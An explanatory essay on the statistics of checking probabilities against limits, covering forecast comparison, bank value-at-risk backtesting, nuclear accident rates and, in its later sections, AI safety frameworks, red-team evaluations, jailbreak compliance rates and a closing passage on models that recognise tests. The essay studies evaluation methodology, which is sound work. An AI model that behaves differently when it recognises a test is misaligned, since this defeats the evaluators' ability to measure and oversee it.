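Henzi and Ziegel's main application uses rain forecasts from 2007 to 2017 for Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports. They compared three statistical methods for correcting forecasts from repeated runs of a computer model: a general-purpose method, a model designed for rainfall, and a simplified version of the rainfall model that leaves out how much the computer runs differ. They fitted each method on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

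The general method did surprisingly well. For forecasts one to three days ahead, the tests gave no good evidence that the rainfall model was better. At four and five days, they gave some evidence that it was better in Brussels and Zurich. The betting test and the Diebold-Mariano test mostly agreed.

The Diebold-Mariano test and the e-value gave different results when comparing the full and simplified models' one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for Brussels. The average Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.117 and 0.118, and the Diebold-Mariano p-value was 0.07, but the e-value against the every-step null was about 130. The data therefore gave strong evidence that the simplified model was sometimes worse, but only weak evidence that it was worse on average.

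Henzi and Ziegel consider their every-step null most suitable for comparing a new method with an established one. A new method that never improves on the old one has little to offer, so rejecting this null is a minimal requirement, but it is not enough to justify replacing the old method everywhere.

Choe and Ramdas test the average null instead. At each point in the record, they calculate a range for the difference between the two forecasters' average expected scores so far. There is at least a 95% chance that every range in the series contains the true difference, however the forecasts and outcomes arise, as long as the score is bounded. If the range excludes zero, the tester can conclude that one forecaster has been better on average up to that point.

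One application of this method compared forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from betting odds for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had a better average Brier score by 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the e-value against the hypothesis that they were no better was 2,979. If the odds were exact, this difference would mean that FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were typically off by about 2.5 to 5 percentage points. The odds' average score was only 0.007 to 0.011 better than that of a constant 50% forecast, which shows that baseball games are hard to predict.

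Choe and Ramdas also reanalysed the one-day rain forecasts. For Frankfurt, they found strong evidence that the general method was sometimes better than the simplified rainfall model, but not enough evidence that it was better on average. The difference between the null hypotheses may not fully explain this result, because the Diebold-Mariano test also concerns the average, and Henzi and Ziegel report that it gave a p-value of 0.02 for the same comparison. Choe and Ramdas's method probably missed a difference because it makes few assumptions and allows the tester to stop at any time.

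A rejection of the average null describes past performance. Choe and Ramdas stress that it does not show which forecaster will be better in future, because the forecasters or the events may change. Someone who uses the baseball result to choose a forecaster for next season has to assume that next season will be similar.

### When the choice of score decides the winner

An exact forecast has the best expected value under every proper score. When neither forecast is exact, which one has the better expected value can depend on the proper score used.

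Take the two engineers who say that a pump has a 2% and a 10% chance of failing in a year. Under the Brier score, the 10% forecast is better if the true probability is above their midpoint, 6%. For the logarithmic score, Henzi and Ziegel give a formula for the cut-off between a lower forecast p and a higher forecast q:

ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] / ln[q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q))].

If one engineer says 2% and another says 10%, their expected logarithmic scores are equal when the true probability is about 5.0%. If the true probability is 5.5%, the logarithmic score favours the 10% forecast on average, while the Brier score favours the 2% forecast. More data would make each result more certain but would not remove the disagreement.

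The scores disagree because they give different weights to the decisions that people base on forecasts. Suppose an owner replaces a pump whenever its forecast chance of failure exceeds some threshold. The two forecasts lead to different decisions only if the threshold is between 2% and 10%. If the true probability is 5.5%, an owner with a 3% threshold should replace the pump and does better with the 10% forecast, while an owner with an 8% threshold should keep it and does better with the 2% forecast.

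Nearly every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses at all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 3% counts about two and a half times as much as one of 8%. A tester who knows which decisions depend on the forecasts can choose a score that reflects them, but should do so before seeing the results.

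A tester can also ask whether one forecast is at least as good as another under every proper score. The higher of two forecasts meets this standard only if the true probability is at least as high as that forecast. To test whether 60% is at least as good as 50% under every proper score, the skeptic therefore has to bet against 60% itself, as he would in a test of exactness. This null is easier to reject than the null for a single score, but rejecting it shows only that some proper score would sometimes favour the other forecast.

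Henzi and Ziegel used this null to compare the two rainfall models on days with a warning of heavy rain. For forecasts one day ahead, the e-value against the simplified model was about 3,700 in Brussels, but the other three airports gave no evidence against it. Because even this demanding claim for the simplified model was mostly not rejected, they found the case for the full model's heavy-rain warnings surprisingly weak.

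### Comparing a bank's model with a standard model

Banks forecast their value at risk, which is usually the loss they have a 1% chance of exceeding on the next trading day. Regulators backtest these forecasts by comparing them with the losses that followed. The usual backtest counts how often losses exceed the forecast. Its null hypothesis is that the bank's model is correct, and the bank passes if the test doesn't reject this hypothesis.

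*Elicitability and Backtesting* (Nolde and Ziegel, 2017) proposes that regulators also compare the bank's model with a standard model. This requires a score that rewards accurate forecasts of value at risk. One such score is a penalty equal to 1% of the forecast plus any amount by which the loss exceeds the forecast. If a bank forecasts $10 million and loses $12 million, its penalty is $0.1 million + $2 million = $2.1 million. If it loses $10 million or less, its penalty is $0.1 million.

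The regulator then uses the Diebold-Mariano statistic to test two opposite null hypotheses:

- The bank's model is at least as good as the standard model. If the test rejects this, the bank is in the red zone and fails.
- The bank's model is at most as good as the standard model. If the test rejects this, the bank is in the green zone and passes.

If the test rejects neither hypothesis, the bank is in the yellow zone, and the regulator has to investigate further.

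As with tolerance and equivalence tests, the choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from a short record. The table shows how often a bank would pass under each rule if the daily differences in score averaged one twentieth of their standard deviation. It assumes that days are independent and that tests are run at the 5% level. A year of trading is about 250 days.

| Bank's model | Trading days | Passes unless shown to be worse | Passes only if shown to be better |
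|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse | 250 | 80% | 1% |
| Slightly worse | 2,500 | 20% | Less than 0.01% |
| Slightly better | 250 | 99% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 2,500 | More than 99.99% | 80% |

With one year of data, the first rule passes most inferior models, and Nolde and Ziegel regard this rule as potentially problematic for regulators. The second rule limits the chance of approving an inferior model to 5%, but with one year of data it also fails most superior models.

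Nolde and Ziegel also simulated 5,000 days of returns and compared nine forecasting methods with an ideal forecaster who knew the process. The usual kind of test, based on the number of losses that exceeded the forecast, rejected only two of the nine at the 1% level of risk. One method that passed relied partly on the wrong distribution, yet losses exceeded its forecasts on exactly 1% of days. The comparative test distinguished the methods better, with the ideal forecaster significantly better than all nine under one score and eight under another.

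They then tested six methods on 10,920 days of returns on the NASDAQ stock index. For value at risk, the two methods that modelled extreme losses separately had the best average scores and were the only ones to pass the basic calibration test. For another risk measure, the ranking depended on the score used, and one method came fourth under one score and first under the other.

A comparison shows only which model is better, so a bad model can pass if the standard model is worse. In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation, losses exceeded the worst method's forecasts on 2.5% of days instead of 1%. If a regulator had used that method as the standard, another method whose forecasts were exceeded on 1.8% of days would have been in the green zone, although the calibration test clearly rejected it. A bank could also stay in the yellow zone by copying the standard model, however bad that model was.

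A less cautious model may also score better than the one a regulator would prefer. If losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, a forecast 29% above the true value at risk has a slightly worse expected score than one 18% below it. Losses would exceed the higher forecast on about 0.1% of days and the lower one on nearly 3%.

Nolde and Ziegel recommend requiring a bank's model to pass a calibration test before comparing it with a flexible, reliable standard model. With enough data, the calibration test would catch a model that is badly wrong but still beats a poor standard.

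## Checking a probability against a safety limit

A safety limit is the highest probability of harm that a regulator or owner will accept. To check a system against it, a tester needs to know only whether the true probability is above or below the limit, so the test should be one-sided. The tester can either presume that the system is acceptable until the data show that the probability is above the limit, or presume that the system is unacceptable until the data show that the probability is below it.

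### Two presumptions, one record

A machine has to fail in no more than 1% of uses. The tester runs 100 independent trials, and it never fails.

Under the first rule, the null hypothesis is that the probability of failure is at most 1%. A test at the 5% level rejects this hypothesis only if there are four or more failures. There were none, so the machine passes.

Under the second rule, the null hypothesis is that the probability is at or above 1%. Now only a small number of failures counts against the hypothesis, and zero is the smallest possible. But a machine that fails in exactly 1% of uses gets through 100 trials without a failure with probability

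0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

This is far above 5%, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis and the machine fails. The two rules give opposite verdicts on the same data because the first requires a critic to show that the machine is dangerous, while the second requires the owner to show that it is safe.

With 100 trials, the result under either rule is not very informative. A machine that fails in 3% of uses, three times the limit, would pass under the first rule about 65% of the time. No machine can pass under the second rule, even one that never fails.

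Bank supervisors face the same choice when they check whether a bank's estimates of default are high enough. Tasche (2022) writes in *Proving prediction prudence* that the European Central Bank asks banks to test the null hypothesis that the estimated probability of default is greater than the true one, which presumes that the estimate is prudent. Tasche argues for testing the opposite hypothesis as well, because failing to reject the first one doesn't prove prudence.

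If a bank estimates that each of 200 borrowers has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, it expects four defaults. Assuming defaults are independent and using a binomial test at the 5% level, eight or more would show that the estimate was too low, and only zero would show that it was too high. Any number from one to seven would show neither, so a bank could have seven defaults, almost twice as many as it expected, and still pass the test for whether its estimate was too low.

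Tasche also recommends requiring more evidence to prove prudence than to raise an alarm. He would run each test twice, once counting all loans equally and once giving large loans more weight. A bank would need both versions to reject the hypothesis that its estimates are too low to prove prudence, but one version rejecting the hypothesis that they are prudent would be enough to alert the supervisor.

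### How many trials it takes to show that a risk is low

Under the second rule, a machine with no failures passes after n trials if 0.99^n is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so the tester needs 299 trials. For a small limit p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number of trials is about 3/p. The same approximation works in reverse. After n trials without a failure, the tester can reject any probability above about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 trials.

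The table gives the number of trials the owner needs to show, at the 5% level, that the probability is below various limits. A single failure raises that number by more than half.

| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

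Three million trials take almost six years at one trial a minute, day and night. The trials also have to resemble real use, since a machine that never fails in a clean laboratory may fail often in a dusty factory.

A machine that fails in 0.5% of uses is well within the 1% limit, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, a machine needs a true failure probability of about 0.075%, or one thirteenth of the limit. The owner of a machine only slightly better than the limit would need many more trials and a rule that allows some failures.

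A tester who plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after a single failure raises the false-pass rate from 5% to about 7.6%. A machine at the limit has a 5.0% chance of passing the first 299 trials without a failure, and a further 2.6% chance of failing once in those trials and never in the next 174. Allowing another extension after a second failure would raise the false-pass rate further.

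A betting test allows the tester to continue after a failure. If a skeptic bets against the 1% limit as though the true probability of failure were 0.2%, his wealth grows by about 0.8% with each success and falls by four fifths with each failure. Starting from $1, he reaches $20 after 373 trials with no failures, or after about 570 with one. When there are no failures, the betting test needs 74 more trials than a test that does not allow the tester to continue after a failure.

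### The Basel traffic lights

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, uses a rule that mostly follows the first presumption. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank that calculates its capital requirement with its own model to forecast value-at-risk each day, a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. The bank counts exceptions over a year of 250 trading days, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept its positions unchanged. The higher count applies, and a day with missing data counts as an exception.

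The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone, which determines a multiplier in its capital requirement. The table shows how often three kinds of model end up in each zone, using probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A model's coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the forecast, so an exact model has 99% coverage.

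| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | 99% coverage | 98% coverage | 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An exact model leaves the green zone in 10.8% of years, while a model with 98% coverage, which produces twice as many exceptions as it should, stays there in 43.9%. If the amber zone started at seven exceptions, the exact model would leave the green zone in only 1.4% of years, but the model with 98% coverage would stay there in 76.4%. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the rule, acknowledges that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low and gives this as the reason for having three zones.

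These differences in coverage matter for capital. If trading results follow a bell curve, a forecast with 99% coverage is 2.33 standard deviations from the average and one with 97% coverage is 1.88. The exact 99% forecast is almost 25% larger, so a bank could considerably understate its potential loss and still have a fair chance of a green result.

A bank in the green zone has not shown that its model is good enough. To show this, it would have to reject the hypothesis that losses exceed its forecasts on 1% of days or more. Rejecting that hypothesis at the 5% level takes at least 299 days without an exception, but the backtest covers only 250. Under the hypothesis, the probability of 250 days without an exception can be as high as 0.99^250, or 8.1%. Every bank would therefore fail if regulators presumed a model inadequate until shown otherwise and kept the one-year record.

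The Basel Committee wrote in 1996 that a bank in the middle zone, with five to nine exceptions, should expect a higher capital requirement unless it can prove that its model is fundamentally sound, for example by showing that markets had become unusually volatile. If the bank finds that an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly, the increase should apply. The increase is calculated by treating the observed rate of exceptions as the true rate. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and if returns follow a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its forecasts by about 13% to restore 99%. The multiplier rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70.

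The probabilities in the table assume that exceptions on different days are independent. In a financial crisis, one sudden change in the markets can cause many exceptions before a bank updates its model. The 1996 framework allows a different response to ten exceptions with one cause than to ten separate ones, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

Individual trading desks face a looser rule. A desk loses the right to use its own model if, in a year, it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% forecast or more than 30 to its 97.5% forecast. A desk whose losses exceed the 99% forecast on 5% of days, five times as often as they should, still has about a 52% chance of staying within the 12-exception limit.

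### Betting against a bank's risk forecasts

The traffic-light rule ignores the size of the losses, so a loss $1 above the bank's forecast counts the same as one $1 billion above it. Partly for this reason, the Basel rules now base capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, although the backtest still counts exceptions to value at risk. Expected shortfall is harder to test because the tester can't simply count how often losses exceed it.

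In *E-backtesting*, Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022) solve this problem with a bet. Their null hypothesis is that the bank's forecast each day is at least as high as its actual risk, given the information available that day. A bank that overstates its risk therefore satisfies the null hypothesis.

The bet is simplest for value at risk. The skeptic can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $100 if the loss exceeds the bank's 99% forecast, which is called an exception. If the forecast is high enough, the ticket pays out at most 1% of the time, so it is worth at most $1 on average. A skeptic who starts with $1 and spends 1% of his wealth on tickets every day multiplies his wealth by 0.99 on an ordinary day and by 1.99 on a day with an exception. After 250 days he has about $2.70 if there were five exceptions, $22 if there were eight and $87 if there were ten. Five exceptions, where the amber zone begins,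 are therefore weak evidence against the bank, and ten, where the red zone begins, are strong evidence.

For expected shortfall, the payout depends on the size of the loss. If the bank forecasts a value at risk v and an expected shortfall r, both at the 97.5% level, a ticket pays

(L − v) / (0.025 × (r − v))

when the loss L exceeds v, and nothing otherwise. With v at $10 million and r at $12 million, a loss of $11 million pays $20 and a loss of $16 million pays $120. If both forecasts are right, losses exceed $10 million on 2.5% of days, by $2 million on average, and the ticket is worth exactly $1.

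A rejection may be due to either number, because the ticket can be worth more than $1 if the value at risk is wrong, even if the expected shortfall is right. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes a test for when the tester has only the expected shortfall. It tries many possible values for the missing value-at-risk forecast and uses the smallest amount of evidence that any of them gives, as in the test of the at-least-one null. But the tester has to assume a particular kind of model for how losses change over time.

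Regulators can set several alarm levels for the skeptic's wealth. In a 2026 article in the magazine *ERCIM News*, Ruodu Wang describes a test on daily returns of the NASDAQ stock index from 2005 to 2021, with alarm levels at $2, $5 and $10. If the forecasts are adequate, the chance of ever reaching these amounts is at most 50%, 20% and 10%, so the lowest level is only an early warning. The test rejected simple forecasts, including ones that assumed returns follow a bell curve, within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. It took longer to reject models that allowed for more extreme losses. The only forecast it never rejected was one the researchers had deliberately set 10% above their most flexible model's estimate.

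Outside a crisis, the evidence builds up slowly. If losses exceed a 99% forecast on 2% of days, the skeptic who spends 1% of his wealth on tickets needs about 765 trading days, or three years, for his average log wealth to reach the log of $20. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies how many days a tester needs when the value at risk is right but the bank understates how far expected shortfall lies above it. A ticket pays only when the loss exceeds the value at risk, so only about six days a year give any information about the error. If the bank reports half the true gap between the two and the excess losses follow an exponential distribution, even the best fixed stake takes about 1,000 trading days.

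### What the record of nuclear accidents can show

Nuclear engineers have to check a much lower limit than banks do, and they have far fewer events to check it against than the 250 results banks produce each year. The core-damage frequency is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

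To prove that the average frequency is below the benchmark, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, on the website Visualizing Energy, puts the world's total at more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021, growing by about 450 a year. At that rate, accumulating 30,000 accident-free reactor-years starting from zero today would take about 67 years. The existing record can't prove that the frequency is below the benchmark because it includes accidents, but it might show that the frequency has been above it.

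Whether reactors meet a benchmark of one core-melt accident per 10,000 reactor-years depends on which accidents count. The researchers Rose and Sweeting estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years, or four accidents in about 14,800 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate, the expected number over that period is about 1.5, and the chance of four or more is 6.3%. Their estimate is nearly three times the benchmark, but a test at the 5% level narrowly fails to reject the hypothesis that the true frequency meets it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one accident per 13,500 reactor-years to one per 1,450.

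Visualizing Energy counts any event that damaged a reactor core and finds ten in 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900. At the benchmark rate, the expected number is 1.9 and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 33,000, so the same test rejects the hypothesis. This count treats the three core melts at Fukushima in 2011 as one event. Counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger, but the test assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami caused all three.

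The website argues that, for several reasons, the risk of core damage is significantly lower than its own figure of one in 1,900. Pooling all the years can overstate the current risk if reactors have become safer. Suppose eight of the ten accidents had happened in the first 5,000 reactor-years and two in the next 14,000. The later period would fit the benchmark well, since the chance of two or more accidents at the benchmark rate is about 41%. But an analyst who chose the dividing line after seeing when the accidents happened could make almost any record seem to show that reactors had become safer.

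The evidence that the industry has learned from accidents is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on the database. They had to rely on lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* uses a data set with more than three times as many accidents as studies based only on the official severity scale. The data set covers the whole fuel cycle and measures each accident by its cost in dollars. More events make a trend easier to detect, but the trend in costly accidents may differ from the trend in core damage.

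Even a clear rejection for the pooled record would not show that any particular reactor exceeds the benchmark. If half of all reactors had a core-damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year and the other half 1 in 100,000, the average would be about five times the benchmark, though half of the reactors would be well below it. A single reactor's record hardly helps to tell the two groups apart, because even a reactor in the more dangerous group has a 96% chance of operating for 40 years without core damage.

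### A limit on the probability or on the estimate

Because a single reactor's record provides so little evidence, engineers calculate its core-damage frequency from a model. They list the sequences of faults that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each fault from data on pumps, valves and operators, and add up the results. They then compare this estimate with the benchmark.

A rule that limits the estimate is much easier to enforce than one that limits the true frequency, because an inspector can check compliance by reading a report. But a wrong estimate can satisfy the rule. For example, the Space Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have met a limit of 1 in 1,000. A wrong estimate can also fail equipment whose true frequency of failure is within the limit. The pump that two engineers assessed at 2% and 10% had a true frequency within its 5% limit, but under a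 rule that limits the estimate, it passes or fails depending on which engineer the owner hires.

An estimated failure probability can meet a safety limit without showing that the true probability does. If the estimate is the share of trials that failed, a machine that works in its only trial has an estimated failure probability of 0%, which meets any limit. To show with 95% confidence that its true failure probability is below 1%, it has to work in 299 trials without a failure.

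An owner who wants to pass also has a reason to look for a low estimate. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of receiving an estimate below the limit, an owner who commissions five independent estimates and submits the lowest has a 67% chance of passing. A designer can produce the same bias, also without lying, by refining a model until the result falls below the limit and then no longer looking for errors.

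The estimated accident rates for some new reactors are far too low for the operating record to confirm. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page by a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites manufacturers' figures of one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for one design and about one per two million for another. Past accidents don't refute these figures, since they happened in other designs. But to confirm the first figure at the 5% level, reactors of that design would have to run for about 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage. That would take more than 10,000 years even with as many of them as there are reactors in the world today.

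For estimates this low, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a frequency of one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that it omits an important cause of accidents and that the true figure is 1 in 500. The overall probability of core damage in a year is then

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. The estimate is a hundred times lower than the benchmark, while the probability that a cautious regulator should act on is twice as high as the benchmark.

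Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) proposed a way to include such doubts. They treated the core-melt estimate of the Reactor Safety Study, the first large risk analysis of this kind, as the opinion of an expert who might be wrong. They then used Bayes' theorem to combine that estimate with the operating record of reactors, including near misses. Their model of the expert's credibility took account of the study's critics. The result still depends on judgment, because someone has to decide how credible the expert is.

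Another remedy is to add a safety margin. Banking rules quoted by Tasche require banks to add a margin to their estimates that reflects the likely range of errors. A strict version would apply the limit to the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which in effect presumes the system unacceptable until the data show otherwise. After 100 trials without a failure, the estimated failure probability is 0% but the upper end is about 3%, so the system would fail a 1% limit. The interval allows only for chance in the data, so it does not cover causes of accidents that the trials or the model left out.

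## Probability limits in AI safety frameworks

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which list the risks they track and what they will do if a risk grows too large. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many limits used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, updated frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

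Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company adds safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. But a capability threshold does not limit the probability of harm, which also depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work.

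When companies and researchers do address that probability, they may state a rate on a set of test queries, which tests can check directly. They may instead give a figure calculated from a model of the risk, which tests can check only in part, or use a word such as "low", which tests can't check unless someone gives it a numerical range.

### Limits on a measured rate

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set two numerical limits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie.

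Both limits are high enough to test with few queries. If queries are independent, 59 restricted queries with no answers are enough to show at the 5% level that the answer rate is below 1 in 20. Five honest responses in a row are enough to show at the same level that the rate of dishonest responses is below 1 in 2.

With 200 restricted queries, the number a model can answer and still pass again depends on the burden of proof. A tester who presumes that the model exceeds the limit lets it pass with at most four answers, while one who presumes that it meets the limit allows up to 15. Read literally, xAI's rule compared the measured rate with the limit, so a model could answer up to nine and pass. Under that rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 20 would pass about 45% of the time.

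Deciding which queries the rate should cover is harder. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that xAI did not say whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the model refused every query in one set of dangerous biology queries, but failed to refuse 9.3% of the most sensitive "dual-use" biology queries, which have legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon. xAI generally ran the dual-use tests without its production safeguards. On two sets of jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.04% and 3.9% of requests. It could therefore pass or fail a limit of 1 in 20, depending on which queries count as restricted and which safeguards are on.

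The dishonesty limit had similar problems. For a model intended for coding, xAI wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit had no such exception. The card for Grok 4.6 reports a dishonesty rate of only 1.90%, but this figure can't be compared directly with the old limit because xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying.

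Neither limit appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. The company now reviews "risk tiers", adds safety margins and makes an overall judgment. The Grok 4.6 card still places the model below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, but the June version gives no figures for them, so outsiders can't use the published test scores to check this claim. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The old limit of 1 in 20 came closer to that standard, despite its gaps.

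### What a clean test result proves

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful output on a set of adversarial prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a tester tries 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. If prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower one after a clean result is

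[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77.

Someone who at first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. A service that handles a million such prompts a day would produce 500 more harmful outputs daily at the higher rate than at the lower one.

At the 5% level, the same clean result does rule out rates above about 0.6%. The table compares each rate with half that rate to show how the evidence changes with the rates.

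| Rates compared | No harmful output in 520 prompts | One harmful output in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the first row, a result of one harmful output still favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five. In the last row, a result of no harmful outputs is almost no evidence for either rate, because both models would very probably produce none.

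A larger benchmark moves this boundary but doesn't remove it. Kaur considers a budget of 100,000 prompts and asks for a clean result that at least halves the odds of the higher rate. This is impossible if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any kind of weapons assistance is that rare, since nobody has reliable figures. If some kind is, developers can't use a clean result on a benchmark of this size to certify that a model is safe in that category, and they need other evidence.

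A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then favours the hypothesis that the model is safe by 9 to 1. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence, so the calculation needs both success rates. Kaur's figures are illustrations rather than measurements. To estimate the actual success rates, testers would need models that they already know to be safe or unsafe.

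Clean results are also hard to interpret when harm takes several steps and an attacker can try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study evaluations that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start an AI agent from a prepared state at each one. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts could be allowed in real use, given this record, if the chance of completing the whole task must stay below 1% at 97.5% confidence.

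The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the record covers only 10. Suppose, for example, that every attempt at a milestone has a 10% chance of success. An agent that restarts after each failure needs four successes in a row, and has just under a 1% chance of getting them within 100 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and has a 99% chance of getting them within 100 attempts.

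### Certificates and stopping rules

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to require a certificate before deployment, as they do for aircraft software. A public authority would first choose the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the certificate covers. A statistical test would then give an upper bound on the system's failure rate. Keeping these steps apart makes clear who decided how much risk is acceptable and gives the certificate a definite pass or fail result.

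The proposed test estimates how often a system will fail without needing to observe any failures. It makes many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and each time records how confident the system is in its most plausible wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how often they would cross the threshold for failure. A threshold six standard deviations above the average would give a failure rate of about one in a billion, the limit that Levy and Perl cite for flight control.

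But with a few hundred samples, the tester would almost certainly see no score anywhere near that threshold. A tail only slightly heavier than a bell curve's could make the true rate hundreds of times larger. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve.

To cover a whole category of inputs, the method averages scores over randomly chosen inputs and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. At the one-sided 95% level, reducing that margin to 0.1% takes about 1.5 million inputs, while about 3,000 direct trials without a failure would show that a failure rate is below 0.1%. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, so it suits an automatic braking system better than a chatbot whose users may try to misuse it.

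In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure that no earlier session revealed. They focus on new failures because developers can prepare for those they have already seen. The chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testing continues, because each new failure becomes a known one. The developer stops testing when an upper bound on this chance drops below a chosen limit.

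The bound comes from a bet against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at or above the limit, say 1%. With the boldest stake that Li and colleagues use, the bettor's wealth grows by 1% after each session without a new kind of failure and drops by 99% after a session with one. From a fixed starting point, the bettor would need about 300 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure to turn $1 into $20. He can't know in advance when the last new kind of failure will appear, so he spreads his money over many starting times and bet sizes. The developer can check the bound after every session without raising the chance of stopping too early.

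The bound leaves out known failures, so a system with a low bound may still fail often. If the developer fixes the known failures by retraining the model, the new model may fail in new ways, and the old sessions are no longer a sample of its behavior. The bound also counts all unfamiliar failures equally, although a 1% chance of an unfamiliar formatting error is acceptable and the same chance of deleting a customer's database in an unfamiliar way probably isn't.

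### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods assume that behaviour in the tests resembles behaviour in real use. The basic version of Li and colleagues' method draws its test inputs from the same distribution as real requests, and an extension allows for known differences. The campaign calculation requires that, whatever happened before a milestone, the agent's chance of passing it is no higher in real use than when starting from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the evaluation doesn't test it.

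Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps can give the wrong probability for the whole attack, even if each step's average rate is right. Suppose every step works if one hidden condition holds, such as a leaked password, and fails otherwise. If the condition holds in 10% of cases, testing each step alone would find a 10% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives 1%, but the true chance of completing both is 10%.

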